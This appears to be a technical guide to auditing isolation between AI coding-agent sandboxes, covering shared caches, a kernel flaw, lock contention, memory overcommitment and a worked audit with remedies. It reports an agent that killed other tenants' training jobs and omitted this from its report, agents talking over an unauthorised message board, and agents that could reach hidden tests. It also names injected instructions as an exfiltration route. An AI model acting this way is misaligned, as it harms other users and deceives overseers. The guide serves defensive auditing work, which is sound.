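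In another test, the researchers tried to tell which of six actions a user had taken on a WordPress website by observing the cached files of its database program. Random guessing would be right 16.7% of the time.

| Set-up | Correct on average | Range across the six actions |
|---|---|---|
| Docker, with special privileges on the host | 99.7% | 98–100% |
| gVisor, systrap mode | 97.7% | 90–100% |
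| gVisor, KVM mode | 49.7% | 0–100% |

The Docker figure is an upper limit because it relied on privileges that an ordinary attacker wouldn't have. The average for the KVM mode combines very different results, since the method recognised every published post and every logout but never the addition of a user. The gVisor tests also relied on an ordinary container to clear the cache between trials, so they don't show that an attacker confined to gVisor would do as well. The study didn't repeat this test with Kata or full virtual machines. The timing difference is established there, but its practical value to an attacker is less clear.

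### A kernel flaw that turned reading into writing

Normally, a container can read a shared image file but can't change another container's copy. Red Hat describes a kernel vulnerability disclosed in 2026, CVE-2026-31431, that removed this protection. An unprivileged process with only read access to a file could corrupt the file's contents in the page cache, while the file on disk stayed the same. Containers started from the same image share the cached copy of its read-only layers, so a corrupted program or library could affect all of them.

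The flaw was present in Linux kernels from 2017 until the fix, according to Red Hat. In May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added it to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit.

In the graph, the flaw turns a read edge into a write edge, which lets the path continue. Suppose that A and B start from the same image on a vulnerable host, with the package cache read-only for A. A could corrupt a shared library that B loads, and B holds the credential for the repository, so the operator's fix to the package cache would no longer limit what A can affect. An auditor who has kept the read edges on the graph, rather than deleting them as safe, can see within minutes of such a disclosure which sandboxes depend on the patch.

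### Red Hat's test of two kinds of protection

Red Hat used this vulnerability to test three sandboxes, each running the same coding agent from the same image with the same model. The first was a Kata microVM, which has its own kernel. The second was an ordinary container with OpenShell, NVIDIA's tool for restricting which files, system calls and network connections an agent can use. The third ran OpenShell inside a Kata microVM.

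The engineers tried to send each sandbox's environment variables, which can include passwords and keys, to a listening program elsewhere in the cluster. In each sandbox, they also used the kernel flaw to alter a harmless marker file, then started a new container from the same image on the same machine and checked whether the file was altered there too.

| | Kata only | OpenShell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
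| Environment variables reached the listener | Yes | No | No |
| Another container saw the altered file | No | Yes | No |

The microVM didn't stop the data from leaving, because virtual machines normally send data over the network. OpenShell's network rules blocked the connection because they allowed only the model's address. But those rules, like OpenShell's other protections, depend on the host kernel and couldn't contain a flaw in it. Red Hat notes that exploiting such a flaw might even alter OpenShell's own program in memory.

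The results support drawing the host boundary and the network boundary separately, but they are weak evidence about how often either protection would hold. Red Hat sells the Kata-based product and doesn't report how many times it ran each test. The engineers also ran the data-sending command themselves instead of persuading the agent to do it. This is a fair test of the network rule, which has to work after the agent has been fooled, but it doesn't show how easily the agent can be fooled. The network rule was also unusually strict. An agent that installs packages or uses a code-hosting site needs access to more addresses, and if it can upload to any of them, data can leave that way.

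Red Hat says the microVM succeeded because virtio-fs, the method Kata used to share files, doesn't share the host's page cache with the guest. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* nevertheless found a timing difference between Kata sandboxes that used virtio-fs. Both can be right, because the guest kernel has its own page cache, so the flaw had no host copy to write to, but a program on the host still reads files for the guest through the host's cache. In that configuration, the auditor should delete the write edge and keep the read edge.

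The test also doesn't show what would happen on a platform like DeepSeek's, where microVMs map shared files directly from the host's memory. There the auditor would need to confirm that the processor prevents a guest from writing to those pages, because the auditor can't rely on the guest kernel to do so.

### Past the host

Many of the most damaging edges lead to systems outside the host. A sandbox may share nothing important with its neighbours on the host and still hold a credential for the company's production database. For each credential, the auditor adds an edge to every system it opens and labels the edge with everything the credential permits, even if the task requires less.

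An agent's credentials can also let its users do things their own permissions don't allow. Podala Narasimha describes agents that manage a company's servers and act with their own broad permissions, whoever made the request. An employee who isn't allowed to restart a server could then ask the agent to do it. In the graph, a write edge leads from the employee to the agent, and others lead from the agent to every server. Podala Narasimha proposes that each request carry both the user's permissions and the agent's, so that the agent can do only what both allow. The paper reports no measurements of how well its design works, so it gives an auditor a list of edges to look for but no evidence that the proposed controls remove them.

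The position of a check determines which routes it covers. If a gateway inspects an agent's tool calls, the agent may still be able to use a stolen credential to contact a server directly. A check at the server covers both routes. Before deleting an edge because a gateway blocks it, the auditor should test whether the sandbox can reach the destination without the gateway.

Tool servers need their own nodes, since they often have more access than the sandbox that calls them. Docker's *Security model* explains that an agent can use local servers' tools through a gateway, and policies for these tools apply when an organisation turns on the governance feature. An auditor who finds the gateway in a diagram still has to check whether that feature is on.

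If one user's sandbox stays open for the next user, or if an agent saves notes for later sessions, text from one task can redirect an agent working on a later one. The auditor can draw future tasks as a separate node, with a write edge from the current sandbox.

Undoing an agent's changes only partly reduces the impact boundary. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* reviews one sandbox design that groups an agent's actions into reversible units and reports a 100% rollback success rate in its own evaluation. A rollback can restore the sandbox's files, but it can't retrieve a password that has already been sent out or uninstall a library that another sandbox has taken from the cache. The auditor can mark each edge as reversible or not, so the operator knows which ones have to be blocked in advance.

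### A message board that no single host would reveal

In July 2026, during a test of AI agents' ability to attack computer systems, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised shared message board. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported this in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*.

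An auditor who inspected only the host's kernel, mounts, caches and devices would miss a board on another machine. The inventory might list a permitted network connection, but it wouldn't show that 1,199 other agents could use the same connection to reach that board.

Two programs on separate physical machines still share any online service that both can write to and read from. A package registry, a code repository, a log collector or a search tool that stores queries can carry messages between sandboxes. Anjali and Swift describe separate machines as the extreme case, in which every resource is private, but that applies to the machines' own kernels and hardware, not to these services.

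When a resource has this many users, the auditor should draw it as a node. Connecting each of the 1,200 agents directly to every other would take more than 1.4 million edges, while a node for the board needs only 2,400, one for writing and one for reading per agent. The graph also shows why the board matters even if nobody posts a secret on it. Agents act on text they read, so any agent that can post to the board may be able to redirect every agent that reads it, which brings each reader's credentials into the boundary.

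To find such a resource, the auditor lists every service that two sandboxes on different hosts can both reach, including services behind a proxy. With the owner's permission, the auditor uses one sandbox to leave a harmless marker in each service, then looks for it from the other. If the marker appears, the service belongs on the graph, and the claim "these agents cannot communicate" is false.

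## Measure how far running sandboxes disturb one another

An edge on the graph shows that one sandbox can affect another, but not by how much. In the inventory for the opening example, the row for the file-system journal ends with the note "delay not measured". That delay could be a few microseconds or long enough to make a test time out. The auditor can find out only by running sandboxes side by side.

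Measuring also shows which shared items matter for a particular workload. Anjali and Swift listed about 2,488 locks that are global to the Linux kernel, but two copies of a workload usually had fewer than ten locks in common.

### Exhaustion and contention

Exhaustion happens when sandboxes together need more of a resource, such as memory or disk space, than the host has. Contention happens when one sandbox has to wait for another to use a kernel object, such as the journal, even though nothing has run out.

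Operators set quotas through control groups to prevent resource exhaustion, but a sandbox can stay within every quota and still slow its neighbours. This is because a control group doesn't count how long a container holds a kernel lock. Suppose containers A and B are each entitled to half the processor and take turns with one lock. If A holds it for 9 milliseconds at a time and B for 1, A has the lock 90% of the time. Earlier research found that such patterns can determine which program runs next, regardless of how the scheduler is set to divide processor time.

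### How LockScope finds what two sandboxes share

Anjali and Swift traced shared locks with a tool they built, called LockScope. The measurement has six steps:

1. Run two copies of the same workload at once, in two sandboxes of the same kind.
2. Record every lock that each copy takes in the host kernel, with the lock's memory address, the chain of function calls that led to it, and how often and how long the copy held it. For Firecracker, this covers the Firecracker process, and for gVisor, the Sentry and the Gofer. Locks inside a guest kernel don't appear.
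3. Discard locks taken while the kernel was handling an interrupt, since that work may belong to somebody else, and locks taken by management programs such as Docker's.
4. Compare the addresses. A lock that both copies took is shared, and the others are private.
5. Divide the number of times the copies took each shared lock by the running time, and add up the results.
6. Search the kernel's source code for the data that each lock protects. This worked for about 75% of the 574 distinct locks in the study.

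Suppose copy A takes locks at addresses 10, 20 and 30, while copy B takes locks at 20 and 40. They share only the lock at 20. If the source code shows that this lock protects the journal's list of modified data, the auditor knows both copies used the same journal.

Programs can share a lock without sharing the data they care about. The kernel keeps its records of files in one large table and protects changes to it with a single lock, so two containers that never open the same file can still wait for each other.

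### What the copies had in common

Anjali and Swift compared ordinary processes on the host with runc, gVisor in its KVM mode, and Firecracker. They turned off the processor feature that runs two programs on one core and gave each core its own part of the cache, so that the results would reflect software. The table shows some of the results. The first number in each cell is the average number of shared locks over three runs, so 0.33 means one shared lock appeared in one of the three. The number in brackets is the combined rate at which the copies took the shared locks.

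| Workload | Host processes | runc | gVisor | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocate memory, 8 KB at a time | 0.33 (226) | 0.33 (0.0016) | 1 (73) | 2.67 (399) |
| Allocate memory, 1 MB at a time | 0.33 (610) | 2.33 (0.19) | 1 (220) | 1.66 (121) |
| List a directory | 2.66 (321) | 9.67 (897) | Not tested | 1.66 (1,336) |
| Create files | 4 (under 50) | 15.67 (1,740) | Not tested | 1.67 (2,367) |
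| Delete files | 3.66 (353) | 3.67 (296) | Not tested | 1 (3,880) |
| Process images | 5.33 (1,799) | 4.33 (1,012) | 0.67 (12) | 0.67 (3.751) |
| Analyse a large graph | Not tested | 8.33 (382) | 5 (419) | 1.33 (59) |
| Convert video | Not tested | 15 (82) | 8 (3.06) | 3.66 (62) |

The leading sources of sharing were the file-system journal and the page allocator, the part of the kernel that hands out physical memory. Every sandbox that asks the host for memory may need the lock on the allocator's list of free pages. In the 8 KB test, Firecracker took that lock at a rate of about 205. It took another lock, which protects the lists the kernel uses to choose memory to reclaim, at a rate of about 193.

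Containers shared more file-related locks than Firecracker did. One of runc's busiest locks, with a rate of about 660 during file creation, protected a buffer pool in AppArmor, a Linux security system. A feature that an operator turns on to strengthen containers can therefore also make them wait for each other.

An auditor can't rely on Firecracker's rates of shared locking in the three file tests until somebody repeats them, because the text and table in Anjali and Swift's paper disagree. They write that runc had the highest rate, followed by the host and then Firecracker, whose rate they call low. In their table, Firecracker has the highest rate in all three tests, and its rate for deleting files is 13 times runc's. They may have been describing the number of shared locks, which does follow the order in their text. The file rates may instead be missing a decimal point. Firecracker's image-processing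 rate is given as 3.751, and file rates of 1.336, 2.367 and 3.880 would be low. An auditor can't tell from the paper which explanation is right. The text and table agree on the memory figures, so the problem seems confined to the file tests. An auditor can still rely on the finding that Firecracker shared fewer file-related locks than runc.

### Adding competing workloads

A shared lock causes little trouble if no workload has to wait long for it. Anjali and Swift therefore also measured how much a workload slowed down as others ran alongside it. In the memory test, one workload ran for 80 minutes. After the first ten minutes, they started a competing workload that made frequent system calls, then added another every ten minutes until there were seven competitors. Each program had its own processor core.

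The memory workload slowed down on the host, in runc and in gVisor, but not in Firecracker. This is because a microVM obtains its memory from the host early on, and the guest kernel then allocates it without further requests to the host. Those early requests made Firecracker's first iterations slower.

With two copies running, the runc containers had almost no contention over memory, but the container slowed down as more competitors joined. Anjali and Swift attribute the first result to the containers' memory limits, which they describe as allocated in advance. That explanation may be wrong, because a control group limit doesn't normally reserve memory. An auditor should test with as many neighbours as the operator runs, because a test with two sandboxes can miss contention that appears with eight.

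When the workloads created and deleted files, host processes and containers slowed considerably as more workloads ran alongside them. Firecracker kept a nearly steady speed, but it was also the slowest of the three when it ran alone.

The results for larger workloads were more mixed. In most cases, short functions such as image processing and model training slowed down on every platform, and no platform was consistently best. Four long-running cloud workloads lost less than 1% of their performance, but each had only one neighbour.

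None of these workloads was an agent. The file tests probably come closest, because installing packages creates many small files. But an agent's sandbox alternates between idle periods and bursts, while LockScope's workloads ran continuously. LockScope also didn't trace sandbox start-up. On DeepSeek's platform, with 3 million starts a day on about 160 machines, each machine starts a sandbox every 4.6 seconds on average, so start-up is part of the normal load. Each new microVM also has to request its memory from the host.

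An auditor can apply the method to agents by recording the tool calls of a real run and replaying them in two sandboxes. Tracing requires a kernel with extra debugging features, which slow it down. Anjali and Swift therefore used such a kernel to trace the locks and an ordinary one to measure how much workloads slowed one another, and an auditor should do the same.

### What lock counts miss

LockScope doesn't count shared data that Linux protects without locks, for example by letting readers continue with an old version while a writer prepares a new one. Its results also don't cover the network, because Anjali and Swift changed their workloads to read local files, whereas agents regularly download packages. Reading shared files can reveal another sandbox's activity through the page cache without lock contention, and sandboxes share hardware on every platform.

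A count is also misleading when one action is enough to cause harm. *ClashBench* (2026) describes an agent that had to produce 12 rows of output from a language model on a machine with a single graphics processor. Two other tenants' training jobs were already using about 80 GiB of the processor's memory, so the model failed to load. The agent stopped both jobs, and its output then passed every check. The agent didn't mention the shortage or the stopped jobs in its final report.

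Ending a program takes very few requests to the kernel, so the incident would barely change a lock count. An auditor would find the risk earlier by checking whether one tenant can see and stop another's processes. The case also connects the two kinds of disturbance, because a memory shortage gave the agent a reason to use a permission that should not have existed.

*KIT* (Liu, Gong and Fonseca, 2023) looks for functional interference bugs, which change results rather than timing. In these bugs, the kernel fails to separate a resource properly, so one container can extract information from another or alter what it relies on. Anjali and Swift describe the method as comparing a container's system calls in two runs, one with a second container present and one without. This is close to a direct test of non-interference, and a single access can be enough to reveal a fault. An auditor can do a crude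 version by running the same harmless queries in sandbox A before and after starting sandbox B, then investigating any answer that changed.

### Sixty-four agents on one machine

Quotas can fail to prevent exhaustion because operators often set them so that they add up to more than the machine has. They do this to avoid leaving memory idle. Zheng and colleagues measured a coding agent that used about 185 MB for most of a run and up to 4 GB at its peak, and was near the peak less than 2% of the time. If an operator reserves 4 GB for every sandbox, a 128 GB machine holds only 32, and most of the memory sits unused.

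Suppose the operator runs 64 instead. With *k* sandboxes at their peak at the same moment, memory use in gigabytes is:

64 × 0.185 + *k* × (4 − 0.185)

| Sandboxes at their peak | Memory in use |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.8 GB |
| 1 | 15.7 GB |
| 6 | 34.7 GB |
| 30 | 126.3 GB |
| 31 | 130.1 GB |
| 64 | 256.0 GB |

The machine's memory can hold thirty simultaneous peaks, and a 31st exhausts it. The true threshold is somewhat lower because the host needs memory too. It also falls as agents repeat commands. If every sandbox retained an extra 502 MB, the worst case that Zheng and colleagues observed, 26 peaks would exhaust the memory.

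If each sandbox is at its peak 2% of the time, independently of the others, the average number at their peak is 64 × 0.02, or 1.28. Six or more are at their peak together about 0.2% of the time, and the machine still has over 90 GB free when six are. The chance that 31 are at their peak at any given moment is about 2 in 10³⁵. A probability that small is mainly a reason for the auditor to check whether the sandboxes really peak independently.

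That assumption can fail when runs start together. In a ten-minute run, 2% of the time is 12 seconds. If every sandbox spent those 12 seconds at its peak within the same 24-second stretch of the run, an average of 32 sandboxes, half the total, would be at their peak at once during that stretch, which is enough to exhaust the machine.

Live agents that start together may not reach their memory peaks together. Peaks tended to come about 65% of the way through a run, but three runs of one task lasted between 222 and 402 seconds, so the 65% points of the fastest and slowest were almost two minutes apart. The risk of simultaneous demand is greater if every run begins with the same large installation, or if a queue releases many waiting tool calls at once.

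In *TenonAgent*, Zhang, Xuan and colleagues (2026) tested both situations by replaying recorded tool calls. When they submitted a mixture of tasks, the peaks rarely coincided, and at low loads the sandboxes ran well without special control. When they submitted copies of one task together, the high-memory phases coincided and many runs failed for lack of memory. The replays kept the original waiting times and never departed from the recorded calls, so they stayed more closely synchronized than live agents would.

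Mixed tasks also failed once the load was high enough. Zhang and colleagues define load as the sum of every run's peak memory divided by the host's memory. This ratio is 2 for the 64 agents above. Their tests went up to 8.6, and at high ratios the machine frequently ran out of memory even when the tasks differed. Independent peaks therefore protect an operator who overcommits moderately, but not one whose host has far too little memory for its runs.

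A separate guest kernel doesn't prevent memory shortages either. Zhang and colleagues also ran Firecracker microVMs on hosts with 8, 12 and 16 GB of memory. Only 20–70% of attempts succeeded without control over how many worked at once. Firecracker did well in the contention tests because its guests rarely had to request memory from the host, but they all still depend on the same physical memory.

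### Timing the agents' own tool calls

Operators want to know whether an agent's commands take longer, or give different results, because of its neighbours. In *TideSand*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the slowdown directly. They recorded agents at work, then replayed the same tool calls five times on a machine that reserved each sandbox's full allowance, and used the slowest of the five as the reference. They then replayed the calls on a crowded machine. Their measure, tool-call fidelity, is the share of calls that took less than 10% longer than the reference, counting only calls that take at least a second.

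Using the slowest of several runs is sensible, because a command's duration varies even when no other sandboxes are running. An auditor who compared just one run alone with one run alongside other sandboxes could easily mistake this variation for interference.

A slower command can also change the answer an agent gets. In AlgoTune, a benchmark in which agents try to make programs faster, the score depends on measured running times. Li and colleagues rescored the same finished programs on a machine that admitted more sandboxes than it could fully supply. Over 32 tasks, the scores differed from the reference by +77% on average, with a standard deviation of 278%. With reserved resources, the average difference was +1%, with a standard deviation of 5%. Since the programs were identical, crowding had altered the measurement. An agent that relied on such scores to choose its next step could discard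 a good program or keep a bad one.

This interference doesn't quite count as denial of service, because every command finishes and no warning appears. For an agent that tunes software, the isolation claim should therefore limit timing errors, such as "no more than 5% of tool calls take over 10% longer than they do alone."

Processor time can also run short. On one of Li and colleagues' benchmarks, the crowded machine spent an hour at 100% processor use, and AlgoTune sandboxes reached 25 times their average processor demand. Zheng and colleagues found that memory ran short before processor time, but they studied ordinary software repairs. An auditor should therefore repeat the memory calculation for processor cores before assuming that memory is the only limit. Some causes of disturbance will remain even then, since Li and colleagues found no ready-made way to divide memory bandwidth between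 sandboxes.

### A controller that protects urgent work

Zheng and colleagues also built a controller, AgentCgroup, to reduce this interference. It puts each tool call in its own control group within the agent's control group, so a test suite and a file search can have different limits. An agent can declare that a command will need a lot of memory. When memory runs short, the controller uses the kernel to delay lower-priority work, then freezes it if necessary instead of killing it. If a command still fails, the controller sends the agent a message with the amount of memory the command used and a suggestion to run a smaller command.

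The published test covered only part of this design. Zheng and colleagues replayed the memory use of three recorded agent runs at 50 times the original speed, on a four-core computer with a modified kernel. The high-priority run peaked at 421 MB and the two low-priority runs at 406 MB each, so the three needed at most 1,233 MB together.

| Memory available | Measure | Without the controller | With it |
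|---|---|---|---|
| 1,300 MB | 95th-percentile wait for memory, high-priority run | 70.97 ms | 50.14 ms |
| 1,100 MB | Runs that finished | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The 95th-percentile wait in the first row, the time within which 95% of requests were complete, fell by 29%. This improvement affects the slow requests that are most likely to hold up a command. The typical wait hardly changed. In the tighter test, the controller delayed low-priority requests 239 times, and the high-priority run took 2.8% longer.

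These results show that delaying some work can prevent a process from being killed, but not how agents respond to delays. No agent was running, and a recording can't declare what resources it needs or choose a smaller command. Three runs are also far fewer than an operator would put on a large machine.

Later tests were less favourable to AgentCgroup. Zhang and colleagues compared their own system with it on virtual machines with four processor cores and 8 GiB of memory. A batch of scientific tasks took 7.9 minutes with their system, 43.4 minutes with no control (including time spent repeating failed runs) and 293.4 minutes with AgentCgroup. Li and colleagues found that AgentCgroup performed much like plain overcommitment, with a tool-call fidelity between 52% and 84%.

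The two groups were promoting competing systems, and Li and colleagues tested an adapted version. This version couldn't create a control group for each tool call, so it applied its limits to the whole sandbox. It also replaced the agent's response to a delay with a fixed rule that raised a command's priority after 30 seconds. Even so, an operator can't assume that the 29% improvement will carry over to live agents. Such a controller protects urgent work by making other tasks wait, so an auditor who finds one should also time the low-priority tasks with it on and off.

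## Turn the measurements into a verdict, with a worked audit

The host and measurements in this audit are invented. A software company runs 40 coding-agent sandboxes on one machine with 32 processor cores and 128 GB of memory. Each sandbox is a runc container with a 4 GB memory limit and its own copy of one project. The agents fix bugs that customers report, so they read text from strangers. All 40 containers can read and write one package cache. A search tool runs on the host, outside the containers, and answers queries about the company's code and documents. The containers can connect to any internet address.

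### The claims and the threat

Before testing anything, the auditor and the company agree on four claims:

- Code: no task can change code that another task runs.
- Secrecy: no task can read another project's files.
- Outflow: no task can send project files to an address the company has not approved.
- Speed: no more than 5% of tool calls take over 10% longer than they do alone.

They also agree on the threat. An attacker can get an agent to read text the attacker wrote, and the agent may then run any command its container permits. The attacker may know about published kernel flaws but not undiscovered ones. The company excludes leaks through processor timing because it owns all the projects.

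The verdicts depend on these assumptions. The host kernel can pass if the company installs fixes promptly, but that evidence would not be enough if the attacker might know of an unpublished flaw.

### The completed audit table

In the table, A and B are two of the sandboxes.

| Shared resource | Access | TCB | Impact boundary | Observed interference | Evidence | Verdict | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
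| Package cache | All 40 read and write | Nothing checks writes | The other 39 tasks and the changes they propose | B loaded a library that A had replaced | Harmless marker library, 10 of 10 tries | Fails code | Read-only mount; a reviewed service adds packages |
| Search tool | All 40 send queries; the tool reads every project | The tool, its database and its account | Every project's files | A received text from B's project | Marker text in B's project, query from A | Fails secrecy | One account per project, checked by the database |
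| Outbound network | All 40 reach any address | Nothing filters connections | Everything a task can read | A's marker left the company | Log of the company's own outside listener | Fails outflow | Proxy with a list of approved addresses |
| Repository token | One per task; can only propose changes to its own project | Code host's permission check, human reviewer | One repository and its users | None | Direct change refused; proposal to another project refused | Passes code | None |
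| Host kernel | All 40, through most system calls | The whole kernel | Everything on the host | None | Filter present on every thread; all published fixes installed | Passes for known flaws | Install fixes within a week |
| Base image and page cache | All 40 read | Kernel | Other tasks' activity | Not measured | Mount list only | Untested | Measure read times |
| File-system journal | All 40, by writing files | Kernel | Speed of every task | 18% of tool calls over 10% slower | Replay alone, then with 39 neighbours | Fails speed | Four volumes; a cap on simultaneous test runs |
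| Memory | All 40, up to 4 GB each | Kernel's control groups | Any task the kernel may kill | None in a week; peak use 71 GB | Readings every second, mixed tasks | Passes speed for mixed tasks; untested for identical tasks started together | Stagger the starts |
| Agent program directory | All 40 read | Mount rule, kernel | Every task | None | All 40 refused to create a file in it | Passes code | None |

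The 18% share of slow calls in the journal row could have had several causes, so the auditor changed one thing at a time. Spreading the sandboxes over four volumes on the same disk gave each group of ten its own journal and reduced the share to 7%. Allowing only 24 test runs at once reduced it to 4%, which meets the claim. The journal therefore caused most of the delay, and competition for processor cores probably caused much of the rest.

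Some rows are worse together than separately. The search tool lets a task read every project, and the open network lets it send what it reads to anyone. One hidden instruction in a customer's bug report could therefore expose the whole company's code, even though the agent's container holds only one project. After filling in the rows, the auditor should trace paths through several of them, as in the graph of who can affect whom.

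### Untested rows

The table has two untested entries. The auditor must not count them as passes, and they also affect the decision about whether to use the host. The auditor can apply a rule from *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026), a framework for judging which claims tests in a bounded environment can support. Under this rule, a reviewer records unclear evidence as unclear but treats it as absent when deciding whether to rely on the claim.

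Under this rule, repairing the search tool would not be enough to pass the secrecy claim, because the auditor still would not know how much one sandbox can learn from another through cached files. The company could measure this, or it could exclude leaks through read times, as it did for processor timing, and write down why. Singh and colleagues warn against removing a requirement just because its grade is inconvenient. An exclusion that the company adds after a bad result therefore needs a better reason than one it agreed beforehand.

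### What a change of engine would fix

The company's engineers propose replacing runc with gVisor or Firecracker. The auditor rechecks the rows, assuming each task keeps the same permissions.

| Shared resource | runc | gVisor | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package cache | Fails code | Fails code | Fails code |
| Search tool | Fails secrecy | Fails secrecy | Fails secrecy |
| Outbound network | Fails outflow | Fails outflow | Fails outflow |
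| Repository token | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Host kernel | Receives the task's own calls | Receives calls from the Sentry and Gofer | Receives calls from Firecracker and runs the guest through KVM |
| Base image and page cache | Shared | Shared | Depends on the disk's caching setting |
| File-system journal | Shared | Shared | Shared, probably with less contention |
| Memory | Can run short | Can run short | Can run short |
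| Agent program directory | Read-only mount | Read-only mount | Read-only disk |

A new engine would improve the kernel row and might improve the page cache and journal rows. It would not fix any of the three failures that let one task alter another's code, read its files or send them out. All three come from permissions the company granted, which each engine would correctly apply.

Moving to Firecracker would force the company to rebuild the package cache, because Firecracker cannot mount a host folder. Supplying the cache on a read-only disk would remove the code failure, but supplying it through a network service that every task could write to would not. The engineers could also keep runc and make the existing mount read-only.

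### Which repairs come first

The auditor should start with resources that many tasks can write to easily and that affect many others. The package cache creates 40 × 39 = 1,560 paths from one task to another, and an attacker needs no software flaw to use them. Changing one mount setting removes them all. Introducing a new engine might take weeks and would protect against a kernel flaw that an attacker would first have to find.

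On this host, the repairs would go in this order:

1. Make the package cache read-only for the tasks.
2. Send outbound connections through a proxy with a short list of approved addresses.
3. Give the search tool a separate account for each project.
4. Spread the sandboxes over four volumes and cap simultaneous test runs.
5. Measure the untested rows.
6. Consider a new engine.

The proxy comes before the search tool because it is quicker to install and limits what an attacker gains from either failure. The order would change if researchers disclosed a kernel flaw that could be exploited from an ordinary container, since the kernel's impact boundary covers the whole host. A company that rented sandboxes to strangers would also move the engine up the list.

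### The dispute over a single score

Andronchik and Lokhmakov grade each product on four questions: how well it resists escape, how much it hides about the host, whether an operator can add further Linux protections, and whether security fixes arrive promptly. They refuse to combine their measurements into one score. They argue that operators weigh risks differently and that the risks have different remedies. For example, a late patch calls for a new update policy, while a weak barrier may call for a different engine.

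There is also a reasonable case for a score, because a buyer has to choose one product and a regulator needs to apply the same threshold to every company. Without an agreed way to combine the grades, each vendor can advertise the question on which its product does best.

Two invented weightings show how much the verdict depends on the weighting. The grades below come from Andronchik and Lokhmakov, converted to 2 for "qualifies", 1 for "qualifies with caveats" and 0 for "does not qualify". The first weighting gives 70% to escape resistance and 10% to each of the other questions, which suits a company that runs strangers' code. The second gives 70% to patches, which suits a small team that relies on its vendor for fixes.

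| Product | Escape | Host details | Added protections | Patches | Total, escape-heavy | Total, patch-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| microsandbox | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| e2b, self-hosted | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| arrakis | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Daytona | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

gVisor leads under the escape-heavy weighting and microsandbox under the patch-heavy one. Daytona moves from last place to third, ahead of two microVM products, although no product has changed.

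The verdict also depends on how a buyer treats missing evidence. Microsandbox gets a 1 for escape resistance even though nobody has publicly searched its engine for flaws. If a buyer counted that as absent evidence, Microsandbox's total under the patch-heavy weighting would fall to 1.8, and it would tie with gVisor.

The grades already involve some of these judgements, so refusing to give a score does not avoid them entirely. Andronchik and Lokhmakov attach caveats to a product that exposes one or two host details and disqualify one that exposes ten or more, so a product that exposes five has no grade. The thresholds work for the five products they tested, but a buyer would have to choose a grade for three to nine details before grading a sixth product.

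Singh and colleagues offer a way to produce one grade without weights. They grade each necessary part of a claim as absent, weak, moderate or strong, and the whole claim gets the lowest of those grades:

grade of claim = lowest grade among the parts it needs

For the invented host's secrecy claim, the untested page cache counts as absent, so the whole claim is graded absent. Improving the kernel row wouldn't change that grade, but measuring the page cache could, so the rule also helps identify what to work on next. But it gives a claim with one absent part the same grade as a claim with six. Someone also has to decide which parts are necessary, and the grade is not a probability of safety.

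A regulator could reasonably set a minimum grade for one stated claim and workload. A general "isolation score" for a product is much harder to defend, because weights that suit one buyer would mislead another.

Singh and colleagues also show how isolation fits among other claims about AI systems. Containment is one of their fifteen dimensions, alongside reproducibility, the quality of the records and how well a test environment represents the real one. In one of their examples, an agent does well on tasks in WebArena, a set of self-hosted websites, and ToolSandbox, a set of simulated tools. They grade the records and reproducibility as strong, but they grade the claim that the agent would be safe on real accounts as absent, because the tests provide no evidence that permission checks would contain it there. Good isolation would likewise not show that the agent does its tasks well.

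### Confirming a verdict with a live test

The auditor has to confirm each important verdict on the running system. *DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026; not the Singh of *AI Sandboxes*), a benchmark of coding agents, shows what can go wrong without this step. It tests whether agents use information from earlier sessions correctly and scores their work with hidden tests.

An audit of the first run found that agents could read files outside their task folder. The program that judged their memories could run from the benchmark's main directory. The agents and the program could therefore have reached the hidden tests and model solutions, so Singh stopped using the results as positive evidence. The scores alone might not have revealed the problem, since one memory method scored about 0.73 before the repair and 0.727 in a later set of results.

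For later runs, Singh put the agents and the judge in containers without those files, and archived the output of three acceptance tests. The tests confirmed that the benchmark's files were not visible from inside the agent's container, that neither the agent nor the judge could read a planted file, and that both programs still worked. The last test was needed because a broken program would also fail to read the planted file. If the container is unavailable, the run is recorded as a failure instead of continuing without isolation.

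Singh claims only that the containers kept the scored files out of the agents' file system. The containers still had network access because the agents had to contact a hosted model. An auditor should likewise limit a verdict to the resources they tested, since testing file isolation doesn't test network isolation.

The planted text should be a long random string, which would almost never appear by accident. In *DreamBench-SWE*, a scanner for leaked answers flagged phrases such as "1-based", which also occurred in material the agents were allowed to see.

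For the repaired package cache on the invented host, the test could go as follows:

1. In sandbox A, use the agent's own user account and its normal shell tool to try to create a file in the cache. The attempt should fail.
2. Use the package service to add a harmless file containing a random string, and read it from sandbox B. This should succeed, which confirms that the test is looking at the right cache.
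3. Have A request a test package that the company has not approved. B should not be able to install it.
4. Run B's ordinary tests to check that the repair has not broken them.
5. Remove the test files, then record the date, software versions and results.

Using the agent's own account is important. An administrator may be able to write to a folder that the agent can't, which would cause a false alarm. An administrator's shell may also lack a mount or password that the harness gives the agent, which would cause a false pass.

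Operators should also test a sandbox at both the start and end of a long run, because its settings may change in between. *RECREATIONWORLD* (2026), an Alibaba project in which agents rebuild an application by using a running copy, starts test generation and scoring from fresh environments so that nothing carries over between runs, but a single run can last up to 20 hours.

One passing test is weak evidence that an intermittent fault is absent. If a pool of reused sandboxes failed to clean up 1 time in 20, a single test would miss the fault 95% of the time. If the failures were independent, the auditor would need to test 59 starts to bring the chance of missing the fault below 5%.

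Live tests can also show that a claim is badly worded. Suppose the invented company approves its code-hosting site, and the auditor sends a marker from a sandbox that reaches a second account on that site. The outflow claim passes as written because the company approved the address, but an attacker could send data to their own account the same way. The company therefore changes "address" to "account" in the claim and has the proxy replace any credential in a request with the company's own. The auditor repeats the test and confirms that the marker no longer arrives.

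### Changes that require a new audit

A verdict applies to the system as the auditor tested it. Many changes to that system affect only a few rows, so the auditor can retest those rows instead of repeating the whole audit.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New mount, including a temporary one for debugging | Files, impact boundary, planted-file test |
| New kernel, engine or base image | TCB, host details, filters |
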